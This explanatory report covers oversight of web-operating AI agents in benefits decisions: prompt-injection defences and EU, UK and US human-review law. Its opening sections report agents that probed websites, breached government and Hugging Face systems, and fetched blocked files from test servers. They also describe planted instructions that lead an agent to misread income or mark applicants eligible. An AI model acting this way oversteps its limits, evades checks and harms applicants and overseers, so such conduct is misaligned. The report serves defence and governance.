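On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry, saying, "Our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before it contacted anyone. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about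 security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

In November, the Australian government accepted an urgent review's recommendations, including mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Legal responsibility for an agent's unauthorised access is a separate matter.

### Overstepping without an attacker

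When the Medicare portal blocked the agent from reaching its goal, the agent kept looking for a way through, even though nobody had planted an instruction on the portal. This persistence is useful when a "Save" button has moved, but it becomes a problem when the obstacle is intentional.

A milder case may be more relevant to office work. Diario TI describes a Transluce investigation that identified three further episodes, in May and June, in which agents probed websites for weaknesses after normal requests had failed. Transluce found no evidence of a successful break-in. In one episode, however, the main website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare blocked a download, and the agent fetched the same public file from a test server, a route the institute had not offered. Similarly, a housing-benefit agent that couldn't open a tenancy record might use an outdated copy from a test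 system and mark a family "ineligible" based on last year's rent.

The Medicare agent was an unreleased model with fewer safeguards, working on an open-ended question. Its behaviour shows that such a breach can happen, but not that it's common. In July, OpenAI also disclosed that during another internal evaluation, its agents had breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026).

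Neither case shows how often agents overstep in office work. But if the housing-benefit agent did something nobody had authorised in just one file in a thousand, that would still be ten files a year.

OpenAI has since added an alarm that goes off when a model in training uses the internet in an unintended way. As a result, OpenAI told the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 84 days, but the notice still came after the intrusion. Such alarms should be based on what an agent does, not on its stated reasoning, because in OpenAI's own evaluations, the written reasoning of its new model Astra revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, according to Fortune.

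### A second program that checks each step

Wu and colleagues built a module that checks an agent's next step before the browser carries it out. It compares the page with known facts, such as a bank's real address, and the proposed action with the user's goal. The module reduced attack success by up to 78.1% on average, and the agents took only 7.7% longer to do their work. If the same reduction applied to the original 67.5% success rate, about 15% of attacks would still succeed.

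The module works better against some attacks on the housing-benefit agent than others. If a document tells the agent to send a tenant's bank details to another site, the action clearly conflicts with the goal of checking eligibility. If the document tells it to pick "eligible", there may be no conflict to find, because "eligible" is one of the two options the agency asked it to choose between. Most of the other defences have the same difficulty, because they can stop the agent from acting outside its job much more easily than they can protect its judgement within it.

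### Limiting where the agent can go and what it can change

**Permitted-site lists.** The agency can configure the browser or the network to block every address except those the agent needs. A general research assistant needs much of the web, but the housing-benefit agent needs only the portal and perhaps a landlord register. The list would stop it from visiting an attacker's site or reaching another agency's server. The list wouldn't block instructions in an uploaded payslip, which is already inside the portal, or control what the agent does on a permitted site. For example, the Medicare portal was open to the public, and a researcher could reasonably have put it on the list.

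An agent that signs in with a read-only account can't save a false mark, provided the portal enforces the restriction. The Medicare agent needed no account, so account permissions did not constrain it. A read-only agent can still disclose what it reads if it has somewhere to send the information. A screening agent also has to record its result somewhere, so the agency could let it write to a separate list of proposed marks. But a false mark on that list does the same harm if another program copies the list into the portal every night.

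Under the principle of **least privilege**, the agent receives only the permissions its task requires. An ordinary clerk's account usually grants more than that. A clerk may be able to change a bank account number or open a neighbour's file, and an agent using the clerk's account could do the same. The agency could instead create an account that can set the eligibility mark on the file currently assigned to the agent and change nothing else. The software between the model and the portal can enforce the same limit by rejecting any other click.

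These limits have to be enforced outside the model. An instruction in the prompt such as "never change bank details" is only text, and an attacker's text may override it. A server can block the change regardless of what the model has read.

Least privilege reduces the damage from a successful attack, but there's little reason to expect it to make the model harder to fool. Wang and colleagues gave their agents only the permissions needed for each task, and GPT-5 still chose the malicious element in 44% of web runs. They did not run the same test with wider permissions, so their results can't show how much the restriction helped.

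### Separating reading from acting

The agency can also split the agent into two components. The first opens the documents but has no access to the portal's controls. It fills in a fixed form with three monthly incomes, the rent, and the number of people in the household. The second receives only the completed form and operates the portal. A sentence planted in a document can't reach the second component because the form has no field that could hold it.

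An attacker can still target the reader. A payslip might cause it to report an income of 2,310 when the page shows 2,910, and the acting component would then apply the rule correctly to the wrong number. But the agency now has a specific figure to check, for example against payroll data. Ordinary code can also calculate the average and compare it with the limit of 2,400, so the language model can't make mistakes in those steps.

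The split design makes the system less flexible. The tenant's note about a corrected payslip doesn't fit the form, so that file has to go to a caseworker. If the designers add a free-text box for such notes and pass its contents to the acting component, they reopen the path that the separation had closed. Shapira and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which stronger protection often takes away the autonomy that makes web agents useful. None of the studies above reports a measured success rate for a split design in benefits work, so the agency would have to measure it by attacking its own test system.

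Filters that rely on a model are less dependable than a fixed form. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents an add-on that uses a small local model to find private information on a page and hide it from the web agent. Its average detection accuracy was 75.4%. It found addresses and health information every time in the test but was less accurate on other categories. PrivWeb was not designed to stop prompt injection, but a filter for hostile instructions would also have to recognise them first.

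### Approval gates

PrivWeb also has an approval gate that pauses the agent when it detects highly sensitive information and waits for the user to choose "Allow" or "Deny". In a study with 14 people, Zhang and colleagues found that users felt their privacy was at less risk and did not report more mental effort. The sample was small and the tasks were everyday ones, such as travel and shopping, so the result may not apply to a caseworker who has already reviewed dozens of files that day.

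This kind of gate requires human approval only if the software detects the danger. A gate before every "Save" needs no detection, but the housing-benefit agency would have to give 10,000 approvals a year. The agency could reduce that number by exempting some marks, but if it exempted "eligible" marks, nobody would check the result that a dishonest applicant wants.

If the gate shows the caseworker only the proposed mark and the agent's reasons, a successful injection will look like an ordinary approval, with an average income of 2,370 and complete documents. The caseworker has to open the payslips to discover that the figures are wrong. Whether people at such gates do so is a question for research on human review.

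Requiring human approval before an agent presses "Save" also doesn't cover what the agent does before then. The Medicare agent sent requests to a public reporting page without ever pressing such a button, so a supervisor waiting to approve changes to records would have had nothing to approve.

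## When does EU law require a person to oversee or decide?

If the housing-benefit agency is in an EU country, two EU laws affect whether a caseworker has to examine a file before the agent's mark takes effect. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that make and use them. For riskier uses, it requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but not that they approve every result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, is more likely to require a person to decide an individual case, because its Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone.

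The GDPR has applied since 2018, whereas the AI Act's oversight rules for benefits systems won't apply until 2 December 2027.

### Is the use on the AI Act's list?

The AI Act divides its main duties, which apply to high-risk systems, between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If the agency buys its AI agent from a software company, the company is normally the provider and the agency is the deployer.

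A deployer can start with Annex III, an exhaustive list of high-risk uses in eight areas. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission interprets the list. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The draft gives housing benefits as one example. Annex III also includes recruitment, checks on individuals' creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

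In its draft, the European Commission considers a system high-risk even if it only evaluates eligibility for a benefit and has no part in granting it, so an agent that only screens applications is still on the high-risk list. One of the draft's examples is a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefits. Another is a system that flags sickness-benefit claims for a person to investigate. Both are high-risk because their output affects what happens to the claim. A flagged claim, for instance, may be delayed or refused.

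Hiring a contractor doesn't take the agency outside point 5(a), because the point also covers systems that private companies use on an authority's behalf.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This is awkward for general browser agents, which companies sell for almost any office task. The European Commission would treat such an agent as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. For example, a regulator could compare Microsoft's guide to building a benefit eligibility agent with the terms of service.

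An agency could also use a general agent for benefits work that its provider has properly excluded. The agency may then take on the provider's duties under Article 25, which matters in deciding who is responsible for a wrong action.

High-risk status doesn't prohibit a system. It means that the provider and deployer have to meet the Act's requirements.

### The exceptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions. The housing-benefit tasks in the table are invented, and the other examples come from the draft guidelines.

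| Condition | Example in the draft | Possible housing-benefit task |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Detecting incomplete forms so that applicants can complete them | Noticing that the third payslip is missing |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in completed work | Checking whether a caseworker's written reasons contradict the figures |
| Detecting deviations from past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier patterns | Finding refusals that differ from those in similar closed cases |
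| Preparatory task | Giving an official references to the relevant law | Finding the rule on irregular income |

The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly. A system that returns incomplete forms may qualify as procedural, but one that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the label is a value judgement. A system that provides general legal references may qualify as preparatory, but one that makes a recommendation on a specific case does not.

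The draft classifies two similar chatbots differently, even though a person makes the final decision in both cases. One answers a case handler's factual questions, such as how old an applicant is, and is exempt. The case handler has to review the information it provides. The other answers legal questions about whether the applicant qualifies, and is high-risk.

The exception for improving finished work doesn't help an agency that wants the agent to reconsider caseworkers' decisions. An improvement may clarify or verify a result, but it may not change the applicant's rights or financial position. The exception for deviations allows somewhat more. The system can flag a refusal that is inconsistent with earlier ones, and the caseworker can then change the decision after properly reviewing the case.

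The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. According to the European Commission, the provider must document its reasons before it markets the system or puts it into service, and register the system in an EU database, which a deployer can check. Authorities can penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### When profiling cancels an exception

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is minor. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement.

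A completeness check that looks only for three payslips does not evaluate anything about the applicant. If it also predicted which applicants would probably fail to reply, so that it could remind them earlier, it would be profiling them. Comparing a household's income with a limit arguably evaluates its economic situation, but this hardly matters for the housing-benefit agent, because its eligibility mark has too much influence for any of the exceptions to apply.

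The person being profiled doesn't have to be the applicant. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that looks for unusual recruitment decisions loses the exception because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics. A system that checks housing-benefit caseworkers' decisions for deviations could lose the exception in the same way if it also profiled the caseworkers.

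### Adding a person or splitting the agent

Adding a human reviewer doesn't make a high-risk system low-risk. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a system's intended purpose, which determines whether it is on the high-risk list. A reviewer may help show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, as with the factual chatbot. But if the agent evaluates whether a family is eligible, a caseworker's later approval doesn't change that task.

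Dividing the work between several agents doesn't avoid high-risk classification either. The draft, which explicitly mentions agentic systems, treats the agents as one system if their linked actions or combined output materially influence a decision about a person. The split design that protects against prompt injection would therefore be a single high-risk system, even though its reading component does little more than copy incomes into a form.

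The same principle affects the completeness check. It could be exempt as a separate tool that returns incomplete forms, but it is part of a high-risk system when the housing-benefit agent performs it between opening a file and picking "eligible". The draft allows an exemption only if the procedural function is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence the examination of the case. An agency that wants the lighter rules would have to separate the tasks in practice, not just in its documentation.

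The European Commission says the draft guidelines containing these examples are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a privacy-compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. In September, the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page still referred readers to the draft. An agency should check for a final version before relying on the examples.

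### What effective oversight requires

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as amended in July 2026. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

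The people assigned to oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
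- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

For the housing-benefit agent, the last item requires that stopping the agent also stop any action its unfinished work would trigger, so closing the browser is not enough. If a supervisor stops the agent after it has saved "ineligible" but before it has typed the reasons, the half-finished file must not trigger a refusal letter overnight.

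None of this requires a caseworker to approve all 10,000 marks. Article 14 has such a rule only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The lawmakers therefore knew how to require confirmation of every result, and they did not do so for benefits.

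Article 26 requires the agency, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A trainee who has to ask a manager before changing a mark might not have enough authority, and a supervisor responsible for 40 files a day on top of a full caseload might not have enough support. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the agency remains free to organise its own staff and activities.

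Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, so those instructions can still make case-by-case review compulsory. If they require a caseworker to confirm every "ineligible" mark, the agency can't review a weekly sample instead.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Annex III systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act shortly before that date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, so late technical standards won't automatically postpone them again.

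The missing standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. By October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for human oversight yet.

An agent already in use before December 2027 falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, the European Commission says that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that starts using an agent early might therefore get more than two extra years to comply. But suppliers often replace an agent's underlying model, and a major replacement could count as a significant change.

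### The GDPR's limit on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit, for example, has legal effects. The rule also covers simple programs. A script that refuses every household above the income limit is automated processing, even though it may not be an AI system under the AI Act.

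Article 22 permits automated decisions on three grounds:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

If an online lender relies on the contract ground, it must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Human review is required only on request, so if the lender refuses 1,000 people and 30 of them ask for review, it must involve a person in those 30 cases. Additional restrictions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health information, which could affect decisions about a housing supplement for disabled tenants.

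The contract ground doesn't fit a public benefit. Consent is also doubtful, because someone who needs help with the rent can hardly refuse freely. The agency would therefore need a law that authorises the automated decision; otherwise, a person has to decide. Germany's social code, for example, allows a fully automated decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

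That person must be meaningfully involved in the decision. The EU's data protection authorities said in their guidelines on Article 22 that a token gesture doesn't count. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who sees only the mark and a "Confirm" button probably doesn't meet this standard.

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. Its title lists the laws it amends, and the GDPR is not among them. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract ground even if a person could have made the decision. This clarification would help lenders more than benefits agencies, which would still need an authorising law. Before relying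 on the current wording, an agency should check whether Parliament and the Council have adopted the proposal.

### When a score is already the decision

A bank refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose what it held about her and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it calculated such scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

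The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

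The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's final act counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 because it did not itself refuse anyone, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if the affected person never objects.

The judgment concerned a probability that one company passed to another, whereas the housing-benefit agent gives its mark to a caseworker in the same agency. The reasoning still seems to apply, since an official who follows almost every mark without checking adds little to the decision. But the Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so the agency can't derive a safe threshold from the judgment.

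The agency's own records can provide some evidence of how heavily caseworkers rely on the agent. In the earlier example, the agent flagged 1,220 applicants as ineligible, and 270 of those flags were wrong. Caseworkers who caught every error would overturn about 22% of the flags. If they overturned only ten in a year, they would probably be relying heavily on the agent. However, a low rate alone wouldn't prove this, because if a more accurate agent made only ten wrong flags, even perfect reviewers would overturn only ten. The agency would have to re-examine a sample of files independently to tell the two situations apart.

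### The housing-benefit agent under both laws

The legal status of a click can depend on what happens next. The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply.

| What happens | AI Act | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate tool reports a missing payslip, and the applicant can send it without losing anything | Probably exempt as a procedural task | Probably doesn't apply, as the effect is small |
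| The tool returns the form, and the claim lapses automatically after 14 days | Exemption less certain | May apply, because the applicant can lose the benefit |
| The agent marks "ineligible", and a caseworker reads the file and decides | High-risk | Doesn't apply if the caseworker's part is real |
| The agent marks "ineligible", and a caseworker confirms without opening the file | High-risk, with doubtful oversight | Probably applies under the SCHUFA reasoning |
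| The agent marks "ineligible", and the portal sends a refusal | High-risk | Applies, so the agency needs an authorising law |
| The agent marks "eligible", and the portal starts payments | High-risk | Applies on its wording, which isn't limited to refusals |

For the completeness check, the deadline matters more than the technology. An agent that can't read a photographed payslip might report it as missing. This mistake delays the claim by a few days if the applicant can reply that the payslip is on page two, but it amounts to a refusal if the claim lapses. The agency could avoid most of this problem by letting the agent request documents but allowing only a caseworker to close a claim.

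For the eligibility flag, the agency could let the agent's "eligible" marks take effect automatically and have a caseworker decide the rest. Caseworkers would then review 1,220 cases instead of 10,000, and the people who stood to lose the benefit altogether would get a human decision. The agency would still need a legal basis for the automatic approvals, some of which could harm applicants, for example if the agent set the amount too low. The European Commission treats the level of a benefit as part of evaluating eligibility under the AI Act.

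### A stricter approach for medicines

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR prohibits using language models in benefits decisions. The EU's draft rules on AI in medicines manufacturing go further. They would form Annex 22 of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which inspectors apply to medicine factories. The Commission published the draft for consultation in July 2025, and the final wording may differ.

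The draft annex deals with critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that don't learn during use and that always give the same output for the same input. It states that manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. A fixed image classifier that looks for cracks in vials could qualify after suitable testing, but a web-operating agent that read production records and marked a batch as acceptable could not qualify even if an expert checked every mark.

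The draft would let manufacturers use language models for less critical work, but qualified staff would remain responsible for making sure the output suits its purpose. Under the draft, if a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, the operator may have to review every output. The AI Act has no such explicit trade-off between testing and review for benefits systems.

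The housing-benefit agent would fail the annex's standard because it can mark two identical files differently. The rule is sensible because test results predict future performance better when a system behaves the same way each time, but a consistent system can still repeat the same error.

A ban on language models would also be harder to apply in a benefits office than in a factory. A factory can standardise its records and camera images, but benefits applicants send letters, photographs and explanations in many formats. Without language models, caseworkers would probably have to read much of this material themselves. Even the split design would not satisfy the draft annex in a critical application, because a language model would still read the documents.

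### Does Article 14 fit agents?

Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't define how effective it must be. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system well enough. Tests of compliance will therefore be complex. Article 14's requirement on automation bias is only that reviewers can remain aware of it, so a caseworker might be aware of the bias and still approve a wrong mark.

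Agents are harder to oversee than systems that give a recommendation for a person to accept or reject, because agents act before they reach a result. The housing-benefit agent takes about 180,000 actions a year, too many for a supervisor to assess individually. In the Medicare case, OpenAI discovered the breach only after 54 days, so a stop button would have helped little unless something had alerted a person earlier. An agent's limits are also hard to understand when it succeeds at a task once and fails at it the next time.

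Critics conclude that Article 14 assumes more control over agents than people may have. An agency could train its supervisors, give them a stop button and record their approvals, yet still notice a harmful action too late.

The reply is that the Act already covers agents. Its definition of an AI system, as the European Commission quotes it, includes systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". Article 14 requires oversight to match the level of autonomy, and the draft guidelines apply the high-risk rules to linked agents. On this view, if nobody can oversee an agent effectively, its provider has failed to meet the design requirement and should restrict what the agent can do. An account with narrow permissions, a list of permitted sites and a delay before marks take effect could make the housing-benefit agent much easier to oversee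 than a general research agent.

The reply is convincing on whether the law applies, but it doesn't show how much oversight is enough. The draft guidelines cover only classification, and the European Commission plans separate guidance on the requirements. Until that guidance or a harmonised standard appears, the agency and its provider have to decide how many files a supervisor can handle, which events should trigger an alert, and how long to wait before a mark takes effect.

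## When do UK and US rules require a person?

UK law now lets a computer make most significant decisions about people without a person examining each case, as long as those affected can find out about the decision and have a person review it. The United States has no general rule, so a food-assistance office, a health insurer, a bank and a stockbroker could use the same web-operating agent and have quite different duties.

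### How the UK changed its rule

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

The new articles cover decisions that are both significant and solely automated. The test of significance is much the same as in the EU's Article 22, so a refusal of housing benefit counts as significant. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

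Under the EU's Article 22, the housing-benefit agency would need a law authorising its automated refusals. The UK's data protection law no longer requires this for most decisions. The agency still needs a lawful basis for using the data and the legal power to let a computer decide. The Social Security Act 1998 gives central government this power for many benefits, but it covers the Secretary of State's decisions, so a local council couldn't simply rely on it.

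The UK still restricts decisions that rely, even partly, on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A solely automated decision of this kind is lawful in two situations:

- The decision relies entirely on personal data that the person has explicitly consented to the organisation using.
- The decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and there are also reasons of substantial public interest.

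This restriction could affect many housing-benefit files, because a tenant may need an extra bedroom for medical equipment, for example. If 1,500 of the 10,000 applications depended on health information and the agency met neither condition, caseworkers would have to decide them all themselves, or about six a day. The agency would also have to identify these files reliably. If an agent missed a doctor's letter, it would wrongly send the file for an automated decision.

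An organisation also can't make significant decisions solely by automated means if it relies on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes for using data. This restriction probably matters little to a benefits agency, which would normally rely on its official duties instead.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected to the change in written evidence to the bill's parliamentary committee. It argued that the bill removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where special category data is used. People did lose that right, but they can still ask for a person, usually only after the computer has decided.

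### When does a caseworker's part count?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published updated draft guidance on 31 March 2026. Organisations should check whether a final version has replaced it. The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September (ICO, 2026), though it still uses the old initials in its publications.

The draft, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives approving or refusing housing support as an example of a decision with a legal effect. It lists five things that the person involved should do or have:

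- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. The ICO says occasional spot-checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The review also has to happen before the organisation applies the decision. If a supervisor opens 200 of the 10,000 files, the other 9,800 decisions are solely automated, even if the supervisor can stop the agent at any time.

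The agency can still lawfully use sampling, but it must provide the legal safeguards for the unsampled decisions. For most files, it can therefore either carry out a real review of each one or automate the decisions with safeguards. The riskiest choice is to have caseworkers click "Confirm" on every file and assume that the safeguards don't apply.

For the housing-benefit agency, the test is whether the person's involvement is meaningful. Another part of the Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. A "Confirm" button might pass that test even if nobody used it thoughtfully.

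The ICO is less clear about what counts as a decision. It says that a system isn't making a separate decision if it only applies a rule that people set in advance, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. The agency's income limit of 2,400 is also such a rule, so the agency might argue that ordinary code comparing an average with the limit decides nothing. But the ICO also says that the rules still cover decisions where a person only enters the data and the system does the rest. The agency's argument would be weaker still for the housing-benefit agent, because that agent reads the documents and works out which figures count as income.

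Ministers can make regulations specifying that a certain kind of human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful, but both Houses of Parliament have to approve them. The agency therefore has to watch for new regulations as well as the ICO's final guidance.

The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, says review should be timely, meaningful and competent. It adds that other public-sector rules may require human review or transparency even when a decision isn't solely automated.

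### What the four safeguards do

If the agency lets the agent decide alone, it must inform people of decisions about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Suppose the agent misreads the first payslip in the earlier example as 2,910 instead of 2,310. The three-month average becomes 2,570, which is above the limit, and the portal sends a refusal.

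The tenant first needs enough information to see what went wrong. A letter listing the three incomes would let them spot the mistake, whereas one saying only that the household's income is too high would not help much. The tenant can then make representations by pointing out the correct figure, ask for a caseworker to look at the file, and contest the refusal. A caseworker who reran the same agent and passed on its answer would be a poor safeguard, because the agent might misread the payslip again.

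These protections depend on people using them. In the earlier calculation, the agent flagged 1,220 applicants as ineligible, 270 of them wrongly. If the portal refused them all and 10% asked for a person to intervene, caseworkers would review 122 files. If 10% of the wrongly refused applicants asked, 27 would get a review and the other 243 would go without help, even if the caseworkers made no mistakes. Wrongly refused applicants may be more likely to ask, but even if 30% of them did, 189 would still go without help.

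The safeguards apply to approvals too, because an approval has a legal effect. This makes sense because the agent may find a tenant eligible but award too little. Under the same Act, a decision by the police or another law-enforcement body is significant only if its effect is adverse. Parliament could have used this narrower definition for benefits but didn't.

### What UK regulators expect of agents

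The ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026. Its director of technology regulation said in the ICO's press release that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), one of the regulator's executive directors says that guidance based on the responses is due in spring 2027.

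The call already sets out some expectations. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) explains that organisations must consider the whole workflow, because an agent's small decisions may together have a significant effect. A person's input at one point in the workflow isn't necessarily meaningful.

This is a problem for an approval gate before "Save", because by then the housing-benefit agent has chosen which documents to open, read the incomes and decided whether a tenant's note matters. A caseworker who approves the mark without opening the documents leaves those choices to the agent.

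The ICO also mentions limiting permissions to the task, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, and registering an owner and purpose for each agent. It expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately. These expectations come from a consultation, so they are weaker evidence of what the law requires than the Act itself.

On 24 November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out its expectations for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It also covers technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. According to The Paypers, a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplies the agent.

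The FCA doesn't require a person to approve every action. It expects firms to understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks those systems create, and which controls can manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. A weekly review of a lender's loan refusals might find a pattern of mistakes, but it wouldn't stop an agent that suddenly began transferring customers' money.

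Firms also have to prepare for customers' agents. The FCA asks them to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. A lender's agent may therefore assess an application that a customer's agent submitted.

In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA proposed no new rules and expected human oversight to be meaningful, not box-ticking. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who could challenge them or where staff should report problems.

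In a Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% of the 105 financial firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people still make, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The firms that took part may not represent the whole sector.

### US decisions that belong to a person

SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, has one of the clearest rules. Federal law requires states to have public employees interview applicants and decide whether they are eligible. This applies to approvals as well as refusals. States must hire these employees under merit-system standards, which are meant to keep hiring fair and non-political.

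A web-operating agent could still collect payslips, compare them with the form and prepare a draft for the employee, but it could not award SNAP benefits based on its own finding of eligibility. The rule mainly concerns who decides and doesn't specify how long they must spend on the file. A state could therefore employ the required staff and still give them too many drafts to check properly.

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that provide Medicare, the federal health cover mainly for people aged 65 and over. Before a plan refuses all or part of a request because the care isn't medically necessary, a physician or another appropriate health professional with expertise suited to the service must review it. The federal agency that runs Medicare told plans in February 2024 that they could use algorithms to help, but had to consider each patient's individual circumstances.

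This rule applies when a full or partial refusal is expected, so it doesn't require a clinician to review a full approval. For example, if a doctor asks for 20 days of nursing care and the agent proposes 12, a clinician has to review the case.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar protection to state-regulated health insurers. AI tools may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Without the ban on delays, an agent could avoid refusing difficult requests by leaving them in a queue. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity. Read literally, this requirement could also cover approvals, although the explicit prohibition on AI covers only outcomes that are worse for the patient.

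California also enacted a law on AI-only firing decisions in September 2026, after the governor vetoed a broad bill on automated management in October 2025. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they set another date, so employers need to check the text before they change their procedures. The law covers firing, so an agent that screens job applications may fall under other rules.

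All these rules require a person between the agent and the outcome, but the kind of person varies. A SNAP office needs a public employee, and a health insurer needs a clinician. An AI expert without the relevant position or qualification would not satisfy either rule, however well they understood the agent.

### Reasons, supervision and appeals

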